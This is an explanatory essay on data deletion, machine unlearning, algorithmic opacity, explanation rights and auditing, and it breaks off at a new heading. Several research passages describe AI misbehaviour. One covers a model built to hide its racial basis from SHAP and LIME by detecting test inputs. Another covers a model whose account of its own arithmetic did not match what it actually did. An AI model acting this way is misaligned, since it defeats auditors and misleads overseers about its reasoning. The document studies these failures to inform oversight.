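Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026), says the law also binds brokers that never register. In practice, an unregistered broker won't download the lists, and the agency has to find it before it can act. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an analysis of four state registries in which hundreds of brokers had registered in one state but not in others. Some may not have needed to register elsewhere, but others probably did. The companies most willing to break the law are also the least likely to join a public registry, so we can't infer much about unregistered brokers from the results for registered ones.

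### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Nobody keeps a record of who downloads a public dataset. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied the consequences by analysing nearly 1,000 papers that cited one of three datasets of images of people.

The creators of two of these datasets had withdrawn them in 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million pictures of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. Duke University's DukeMTMC came from eight cameras that filmed more than 2,000 people on campus. Duke took it down after finding that the researchers had filmed outdoors and let anyone download the footage, both departures from the plan its ethics board had approved. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

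Researchers went on publishing work based on both datasets after they were withdrawn. Taking down the originals did not remove the copies on other websites or the versions other groups had produced, such as a cleaned-up MS-Celeb-1M for training face recognition systems. Developers had also released models trained on the images, some under licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had offered the images only for non-commercial research.

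Some of those researchers may not have known about the withdrawal. Others had a reason to keep using the data, since researchers usually show that a new method beats an old one by testing both on the same data. A creator who makes people apply for access would know whom to contact, but would still have to rely on them to delete their copies. Most of the people in the pictures do not know that they are in them.

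### What a trained model keeps

Even if every holder deletes every copy, a model trained on the data may still reflect them. A simple average shows why. Suppose the analytics firm knows how many hours five people drove at night last month, and the average is 12. One of them, who drove 40 hours, asks the firm to delete her record. If the firm deletes the record but keeps the average, anyone who can see the average and the other four records, which add up to 20 hours, can recover hers: 5 × 12 − 20 = 40.

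An average is easy to correct. If n people have an average of m and the firm removes a person whose value is x, the new average is (nm − x)/(n − 1), which here is (60 − 40)/4 = 5 hours. A neural network has no such formula. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Without the driver's record, every step after the first one that used it would have been slightly different.

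Machine unlearning means trying to remove a record's influence without retraining the whole model. Ideally, the result is a model that the firm could equally well have obtained by training without the record. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed one way to achieve this exactly. The firm divides its data into, for example, 20 groups, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To remove the driver's record, it retrains only the model for her group, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The small models may be less accurate because each has seen less data. The savings also shrink when many people ask at once. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 groups. The hundreds of thousands of requests in a DROP download would affect all of them, so the firm might as well retrain the whole model once per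 cycle.

Other methods remove a record's influence only approximately. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), Chuan Guo and colleagues adapted a guarantee from differential privacy. A parameter, ε, limits how much the probability of producing any given model can differ between unlearning a record and retraining without it. They proved that their method meets this standard for simple linear models, but the proof doesn't extend to training a whole neural network.

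Researchers have had more trouble with language models. Pratyush Maini and colleagues built a test called TOFU (2024) from the biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They trained a model on the biographies, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared it with a model that had never seen those. None of the methods they tried produced a close match. In a second 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that had supposedly forgotten certain texts. On average, models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding often erases the change. Newer techniques may survive rounding, but a company can't be sure the information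 is gone just because the model stops giving the right answers.

Unlearning is also hard to prove. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights. An outsider therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether the firm has removed the record, and would have to check how the firm trained the model.

How much this matters depends on the model. A language model might memorise the porter's address and repeat it to a stranger. Since 2025, California's general privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, so a request to delete the address could plausibly cover the model. A formula for scoring drivers, by contrast, contains almost nothing about any one of the million people whose records shaped it. Removing the porter's record would barely change the formula,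 and the firm could still use it to score the porter. Perfect unlearning would put the porter in the same position as someone who had refused consent at the start, because companies could still make inferences about the porter from other people's data.

### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can avoid the technical problem by ordering the company to destroy the whole model. The FTC did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The company had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but had kept them, and it had used some customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC made it delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces computed from them, and the models and algorithms developed with them.

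The agency had included a similar term in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that harvested data from Facebook profiles. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected illegally from children. In 2023 it went further, ordering the pharmacy chain Rite Aid not only to delete the images from its face recognition system and any algorithms based on them, but also to tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

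These orders remove the reward for breaking the law. A company that has to delete only the data can keep a product it built with them, and may well decide that the breach was worth a fine. But the FTC first has to learn about the violation and prove or settle the case, and it then relies largely on the company's own written confirmation that it has deleted the model. Deleting a whole model can also be disproportionate. It is reasonable for one app's face recognition model when the company obtained much of the training data improperly, but if one person withdraws consent, destroying a language model that took months to train would be hard to justify to its other users.

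European regulators have a similar power. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that these authorities can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. It also concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would make it easier to show that training on such data was lawful.

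### Tracing data from firm to firm

Deletion would be much easier if every company recorded where each person's data came from and where they went. Few do, even inside their own systems. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) cites an estimate from a leaked Facebook memo that comprehensively tracking the company's internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of programming.

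Many cheaper tools require programmers to label data or code by hand, and some need special hardware. Facebook built a system that automates deletion, but Liao and colleagues think only a company of its size could have afforded the work. Others can't easily reuse the system because it is so closely fitted to Facebook's databases. Shared standards for sending privacy requests between companies cost less to adopt, but they don't assure people that the recipient has carried out their request.

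Liao and colleagues propose a protocol called OTRACE, which would let people see who has their data, for what purpose, under what terms and with whom the holder has shared them. They assume that a company may cheat, and aim to make it likely enough that someone will identify the company and hold it legally responsible. They don't try to make cheating impossible because the cryptography for that takes a lot of resources. This seems a sensible compromise for banks or hospitals, which want to keep their licences and whose customers choose to share data with other services.

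It suits the broker market less well. If a broker sells a copy without recording it, the porter can't see the sale in the record, and the buyer has no reason to report it. Legislators would have to make participation compulsory and punish unrecorded sales, and investigators would still need another way to find those sales. A complete record of who holds the porter's data would itself be sensitive.

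## Kinds of opacity and what each one prevents

If the hospital porter traced the location readings from the weather company to the insurer, the porter would learn that an analytics firm had calculated a driving score, but not why the score was so bad. Prabhu's conclusion about oversight starts from the problem that outsiders often cannot learn how an algorithm reaches its results. But "opacity" covers several different obstacles, and a remedy for one may not remove the others.

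In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where someone knows how the system works but won't disclose it. A company may be protecting its formula from competitors, or a tax office may be hiding the signs of fraud it looks for from cheats. The second is lack of skill, where the code is available but the person looking at it can't read it. The third is a mismatch between machine learning at scale and human reasoning. A model may weigh thousands of inputs at once, so even its builder, who can look up every number in it, can't use those numbers to explain its decisions.

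One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would say a figure is a 9 because it has a loop and a tail, but the units inside the network responded to patches of light and dark that matched no loop, tail or other stroke. Another is a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. Anyone can read a single weight, but the total does not resemble a person's reason for distrusting an email, such as that a stranger is offering a fortune.

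| Obstacle | Person affected | Court or regulator | Builder | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate secrecy | Blocked | Blocked, unless it can order disclosure | Not blocked | Disclosure, at least to a court or regulator |
| Lack of skill | Blocked | Blocked, unless it has experts | Not blocked | Expert advisers, plain explanations, education |
| Mismatch with human reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Partly blocked | Simpler models, better explanation methods, testing from outside |

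Removing one obstacle often exposes another. If a court ordered the analytics firm to publish its formula, the porter would still need an expert to read it, and if the formula were a neural network with a million weights, even the expert might not be able to explain its results.

### Publishing the source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a secret algorithm's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its operator to account.

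Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Rice's theorem also sets a theoretical limit. For any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no general procedure can always decide correctly whether any given program has it. But an engineer can still prove things about a particular program, especially one designed with such proofs in mind.

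With machine learning, the code reveals even less. It contains the method for learning from data, but the learned rule is stored in the model's weights. The analytics firm's code might show that the firm fitted a model to past insurance claims, but not how heavily the model penalises movement at three in the morning.

Even if the porter can read the rule, they still don't know whether the firm used it. This is hardest to check when a system makes random choices. In 2011 the US State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won its visa lottery, then cancelled the results because a programming error had picked most of the winners from the first two days of applications. That error left a visible pattern, but an official who secretly reran a working lottery until a friend won would not leave one. Publishing the code would not expose the cheating, because every run would be consistent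 with it.

Publishing the rule behind a decision can also do harm. Tax cheats could learn which warning signs to avoid, and explaining one person's credit decision might reveal data about other people. Kroll and colleagues therefore looked for a way to check a decision without publishing the rule.

### Proof without disclosure

Their basic goal is procedural regularity, which means that an organisation decides every case under rules it fixed beforehand and applies consistently. Two cryptographic tools can demonstrate this while the rule stays secret. For the analytics firm, it would work like this:

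1. Before scoring anyone, the firm publishes a commitment to its formula. This is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the formula from it, and the firm can't later swap in a different formula.
2. When the firm scores the porter, it makes two more commitments, one to the porter's data and one to the score.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the three envelopes fit together without opening them.
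4. If the porter sues, a court can order the firm to open the envelopes, and can check that the contents match what the firm sealed.

In symbols, the firm publishes A, B and C and proves that it knows a formula f, data x, a score y and secret keys r₁, r₂ and r₃ such that

A = Com(f, r₁), B = Com(x, r₂), C = Com(y, r₃) and y = f(x)

where Com is the function that makes a commitment. If the firm uses the same A for every customer, each of them can be sure that it used the same formula. The visa lottery could use a similar method. The government would commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with numbers it doesn't control, such as ones the applicants choose. It could then no longer rerun the draw until it liked the result.

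A firm can also prove some facts about the formula itself, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system for proving that a secret model meets a measure of fairness. The system uses the model's weights and summary facts about the inputs, which takes much less computation than proving every individual decision.

None of this would have helped the porter much. The porter was on a bus, so the score would be wrong even if the firm proved that it had applied its formula correctly to the location readings. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule may be a bad one. The firm might also lose or withhold the key to an envelope. They suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents.

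### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes between milliseconds and a few seconds. Making one takes much more computation, because the prover has to redo the calculation in a form suited to cryptography and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported computing requirements of the main systems, and *zkComposer* (2026) includes a direct comparison for a system called zkGPT.

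| System | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) | 13 minutes |
| zkGPT | A language model's response, with 64 tokens | 148 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for the response itself |
| VeriLoRA | One step of further training for a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
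| FairZK | The fairness of a model with 47 million parameters | Under 6 minutes |
| Attestable | Text from a 31-billion-parameter language model | 0.02 seconds per token |

The figures come from different machines and security settings, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Attestable, a commercial system, takes about a twentieth as long per token as zkLLM. Its model is more than twice as large, although it ran on a newer graphics processor. Delays that looked too long for a chatbot may soon become acceptable.

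The computing time that proofs require may already be a minor problem for the decisions that most concern regulators. A formula for scoring drivers is tiny compared with a language model. Commitments also take much less time than proofs, so a firm could commit to every decision and prove only the ones that a regulator picks afterwards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a model's entire calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one for a 7-billion-parameter model. The lightweight method checks only a sample of the calculation and relies on an assumption about how neural networks behave instead of a full cryptographic guarantee.

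According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for supervising fair lending, most companies that want to prove compliance without revealing data run the calculation inside a protected part of a chip. The chip maker then confirms to the examiner what ran there. This is fast, but the examiner has to trust the chip maker instead of the bank.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit in which a lender proves that its credit scores came from the approved model. The auditor gets a verdict of "compliant" or "non compliant". The audit would catch a lender that secretly switched models, but somebody still has to decide whether the model deserved approval.

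### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the idea that looking inside a system makes it governable, and list ten limits of transparency. Among them, disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do about it. An organisation can bury one damaging document under thousands of harmless ones. Professionals may guard their expertise by disclosing only what flatters it. If nobody has the power to act on a disclosure, people may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford's example is the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for it to open up.

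They also warn that openness can expose vulnerable groups, that there is little evidence it creates trust, and that a disclosed system may soon change. Their most fundamental objection is that an algorithmic system consists of people, institutions and data as well as code, so looking inside one component may reveal little about how the whole system behaves. They would rather examine how the parts interact.

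The porter's case supports their point. An expert could study every weight in the driving formula without finding the mistake, because the formula may work well for drivers. The error comes from feeding it readings from a passenger's phone.

Their other limits apply most to publishing information and hoping that the public will act on it. A regulator with engineers, legal powers and a budget can sort through the documents and punish the firm. *Transparent to whom* likewise argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. California's broker registry partly answers the example about data brokers, since the state has added deletion duties and daily fines to disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* finds that open-government laws have also fallen short for governments' own algorithms, and that reformers have moved away from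 demanding source code and data.

### Two courts and two secret scores

A court can usually order disclosure or hire an expert, so secrecy and lack of skill should hinder it less than they hinder the porter. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the secrecy. A judge had read a report in which a program called COMPAS rated Eric Loomis a high risk for reoffending, then sentenced him to six years for offences that included attempting to flee the police. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated the scores. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the company had not designed the program for sentencing.

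Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scientific validity of a secret formula. All seven justices held that a judge may consider the score within certain limits, including that it must not determine the sentence. Loomis had been able to check his own answers and the public records used to calculate the score. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, published in Today's General Counsel, reports that officials must also attach warnings, including that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin.

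These safeguards are weak. Checking the answers would reveal a wrong age or a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a badly chosen weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it. The court could have considered confidential disclosure to a defence expert, which would at least have removed the secrecy. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court later ordered the maker of DNA analysis software to give the defence its source code despite a claim of trade secrecy.

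In 2020, the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that linked records from several agencies to look for benefit and tax fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. The court said that it therefore could not verify what kind of system SyRI was or whether it discriminated. The law also didn't require the government to tell people that it had flagged them. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

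The secrecy was similar in both cases, but the courts differed on who should bear the consequences. Loomis had to show that the secrecy made his sentencing unfair. In The Hague, the state had to justify an intrusion into private life, so anything the court couldn't check counted against the state. Under the Dutch approach, a government can still keep a model secret, but it risks having a court stop it from using the model.

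### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required, and who had to provide it when one firm calculated a score and another acted on it. The scoring firm could say it hadn't decided anything, and its customer could say it didn't know the formula.

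The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the firm that knows the formula, which helps people at the end of a data chain.

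In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it gave her showed very good credit, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

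An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the agency should disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about CK, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. The Court of Justice instead said that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people would understand neither. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

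The judgment deals with each of Burrell's obstacles:

- **Secrecy.** A company that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in advance, as an Austrian provision generally did. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.
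- **Lack of skill.** The company must explain the decision in plain language, so the person does not have to hire an expert.
- **Mismatch with human reasoning.** The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

The last of these is the most demanding, because a company may be unable to explain its model even when ordered to. Read strictly, the requirement means a company shouldn't use a model for such decisions if it can't explain the results. In practice, many companies will probably offer a simplified account, and a regulator will have to judge whether it is true.

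Enforcement may also be slow. CK had a final court order against the agency in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce it. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

### What the porter could find out

If the porter lived in Lyon, the analytics firm would probably have to explain the score, provided that the insurer relied heavily on it and the higher premium counted as a significant effect. Refusing to insure the porter would more clearly count as one than a small increase would. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions involving high-risk AI systems, but its list of those systems includes pricing for life and health insurance, not car insurance.

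An American insurer would owe the porter less. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that charges more because of a consumer report must tell the customer and name the firm that supplied it. The customer can get a free copy of the file and dispute any errors, but the act doesn't require the firm to include risk scores in that copy. The porter might therefore see a list of late-night "drives" and could recognize them as bus rides, but never learn what score they produced.

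### What explanations can establish

The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested is called a counterfactual. The firm changes one fact, runs the model again and reports the new result. For example, it might tell the porter, "Without journeys between midnight and five, your score would have been 30 instead of 80." If the firm reports the result honestly, this statement about the model is exact, however complicated the model is. It would also point the porter to the mistake. But the firm can choose which facts to change, and may leave out an embarrassing one.

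Other methods divide a score among its causes. A popular one, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the average driver scores 20, where higher means riskier. An otherwise average driver with the porter's night journeys would score 50, and one with the porter's hard braking would score 30. The porter, who has both, scores 80, which is 60 points above average. If we add the night journeys first, they contribute 30 points, but if we add them after the braking, they contribute 50. SHAP averages the two, so the night journeys get 40 of the 60 points and the braking gets the other 20.

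The result looks precise, but it depends on what the firm treats as average. A dishonest firm can also manipulate it. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 for SHAP and for LIME, another common method. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, so the researchers built a model that predicted reoffending purely from race on real cases but used a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. A regulator who relies on such explanations therefore needs some assurance about the model that produced them, which a cryptographic proof could help provide.

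Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a language model's answer inside its network. In 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal signals that corresponded to Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer tools may do better, but finding one cause of one answer doesn't show that a model never uses a forbidden factor.

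Asking the model how it reached an answer is less reliable. The same team had the model add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but inside the network the researchers found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

### Simple models

If explanations of complex models are uncertain, an organisation could use a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

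One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had similarly found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

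A defendant could apply Rudin's rules without a computer. He would also see at once that they treat young men differently from young women, and could argue about whether that is fair. This would have been useful to Loomis, who also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

Simple models do well mainly when the data are a table with a moderate number of meaningful columns, as many credit, insurance and court records are. They do much worse with photographs, speech and ordinary text. Location readings fall in between, because a firm can first turn them into columns such as hours travelled at night. So for many legally important decisions, the mismatch Burrell describes seems avoidable.

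But a simple model helps outsiders only if they can see it. Rudin's rules would have been just as opaque to Loomis if a company had kept them secret. Companies have a reason to keep such rules secret, because few customers would pay for a formula they could memorise.

### Are people any clearer?

The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* argues against imposing transparency requirements on AI that we wouldn't impose on people. It quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who says that human intelligence has always been a black box. Nobody can inspect a judge's neurons, and the reasons a judge gives may not be the real ones.

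But the law does impose requirements on people. Judges usually have to give reasons that a higher court can review, and lawyers can cross-examine witnesses. Machines also allow checks that people don't. The analytics firm can run its model a thousand times with one fact changed, but a judge can't rehear a case with no memory of the first hearing. Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation can declare a computer's rules in advance and verify them later, while human bias is hard to find. The comparison with people justifies accepting imperfect explanations from machines, but not giving up the additional checks that machines make possible.

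Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no system is wholly inscrutable, because someone chose its purpose, set its requirements and decided, on some evidence, that it worked well enough to use. An advertising company may be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows which measures of success justify the system's cost. Kroll wants outsiders to ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. He calls it malpractice if a company has no answers.

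He is also sceptical about an individual right to an explanation. A wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and people tend to trust machines too readily. An explanation of one person's case can't show whether a system treats whole groups unfairly, though a regulator who reads the test results might find out.

Kroll's argument is convincing about responsibility. A company that can't explain a score can still explain why it thought the score was good enough to sell, and a regulator can judge that explanation. If the analytics firm had to produce its test records, an inspector who knew nothing about the formula's weights could still ask whether the firm had ever tried it on people who travel by bus.

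Kroll's argument doesn't fully address Burrell's point, though, because knowing why a firm adopted a system is different from knowing how the system reached a particular result. Kroll accepts that the people who need design records usually can't get them, which he blames on the power of the companies that hold them. Much of the problem is then secrecy, the obstacle that a legislature can most easily remove. The argument is also weaker when one firm builds the system and another uses it. The developer of a general-purpose language model may have tested it thoroughly without considering insurance, and the insurer that adopts it may have run no tests.

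## What an audit can and cannot show

If neither the analytics firm nor the insurer has tested the driving score on bus passengers, an outside auditor could. She could carry a phone on a few hundred bus journeys, have the firm score the readings, and count how often the score wrongly labels her a risky driver. She wouldn't need to understand the formula, so opacity hinders testing a system less than explaining it.

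If an auditor tested whether bus journeys raise a score that a firm sells, her results would mean little without a standard that defines failure. The standard might be that bus journeys must never raise the score, or that they may do so no more than one time in twenty. She would also need enough access to run the test, and a sample of journeys that resembles the ones people really make. If she found a problem, someone would need the power to act on it, for example by fining the firm or stopping it from selling the score.

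A standard is easiest to set when the law specifies exactly what must happen, as California's deletion rules for data brokers mostly do. A standard for fairness is harder to set because there is more than one to choose from. A hiring tool could be required to select men and women at the same rate or to treat equally qualified men and women alike, and it can meet either requirement while failing the other.

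The auditor also has to be independent. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may hesitate to deliver bad news. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

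Even with an honest auditor, an organisation that knows it is being tested may behave differently from usual.

### Outputs, code and records

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the organisation lets her see. For the driving score, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Access | What she sees | What she could establish | What she could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
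| Outputs only | Scores for the journeys she submits | That the firm gives some bus passengers bad scores | The cause, and faults in journeys she never tried |
| Data and code | The formula and the journeys used to fit it | That the firm fitted the formula without any bus journeys | What the firm knew, and how insurers use the scores |
| The organisation's records | Complaints, internal tests, contracts | That the firm knew about the problem and sold the scores anyway | Anything nobody wrote down |

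*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. "Black-box" access lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs, while "white-box" access lets them inspect the model itself, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives them related material, such as the model's code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

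An auditor can prove that a system has a fault by finding one bad output, but she can't prove that it has none, because nobody can try every input. She has to guess which inputs matter, and her guesses can bias the result. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, she can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter blocked its answer.

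Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model flatters its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to users who claim to be conservative or liberal. If she finds no differences, she may have tried the wrong conversations. With white-box access, she can check whether the model's internal signals differ between the two kinds of user. If they don't, she has much stronger evidence that the model won't flatter people based on their politics. She can also use the weights to search for inputs that cause failures, which is usually faster than guessing. And she can retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities come back.

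Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's weights, since a leaked model could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises. They point out that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already handle secrets under similar arrangements.

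In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google was partly right, at least about source code on its own. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also see advantages in output testing. It provides evidence about the particular system under audit, it works regardless of how that system is built, and an auditor can repeat it as often as she likes. But they consider it only the minimum for an informative audit.

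Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques but did not run the same audit at several levels of access, so their paper doesn't show how many more faults an auditor would find at each level. Their argument is strongest for large neural networks. If the driving formula had only ten inputs, an auditor could change them one at a time and learn a lot from the scores alone. She would still have to trust that the firm used the same formula for its customers, though a cryptographic proof could confirm this.

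### How many people an audit needs

American regulators often use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination in hiring. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. Auditors call this result the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Auditing the Audits* with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the threshold.

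With so few applicants, this ratio is weak evidence either way. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

An auditor can plan for this by deciding how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true selection rates are p₁ and p₂ and the groups are equally large, the number of people she needs in each is about

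n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. For rates of 5% and 4%, it is 7.85 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,740. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but an audit of the more selective employer needs more than 17 times as many applicants to detect the difference.

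Small minorities make the problem worse. If the group with the lower rate makes up only 2% of applicants, the auditor needs far more applicants in total. She needs fewer people from that group than the formula suggests, however, because she can measure the majority's rate almost exactly.

| Selection rates | People per group, if the groups are equal | Total applicants, if the smaller group is 2% |
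| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | About 9,600 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,740 | About 154,500 |

Few employers have 154,500 applicants for similar jobs, so an audit that finds no significant difference for a small group may have had too few applicants from that group to detect one.

### Testing Facebook from outside

Outsiders can learn a lot about a system from its outputs when they control the inputs carefully, as a study of Facebook's advertising shows. In 2019 the US housing department accused Facebook of enabling discrimination in housing advertisements. The company replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's ad delivery system contributed. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested that system by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads and using Facebook's own reports to see who received them.

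The researchers changed one thing at a time. When they ran the same ad with different daily budgets, the audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. The likely reason is the kind of competition that Dwork and Ilvento had described, in which other advertisers bid more to reach women and ads with small budgets lose those auctions.

The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. The difference appeared as soon as the ads started running, which suggested that Facebook was predicting who would be interested before anyone had responded.

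To test this, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square. The ads targeted all American adults, but their audience was still about 60% male when the invisible picture showed a stereotypically male interest, compared with about 45% male when it showed a stereotypically female one. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software had probably classified the images.

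Measuring race was harder because Facebook didn't report it. The researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race, to build a target audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reported where the people who saw an ad lived, so the researchers could infer viewers' race from their location. They had to leave out about 10% of deliveries, which fell outside the chosen areas.

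Finally, they ran ads for real job listings at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Because every ad faced the same competition, the differences must have come largely from how Facebook handled the ads' content.

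The study showed that an advertiser who didn't discriminate could still get a very unequal audience. It couldn't show how the image software worked or how most employers' ads were delivered, and it didn't settle whether the differences were illegal. Someone with access to Facebook's records could have studied the delivery of every job ad on the site. Even so, the researchers found a problem in a secret, real-time system without the company's help. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads and agreed to build a system to reduce such differences.

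### Amsterdam's welfare model

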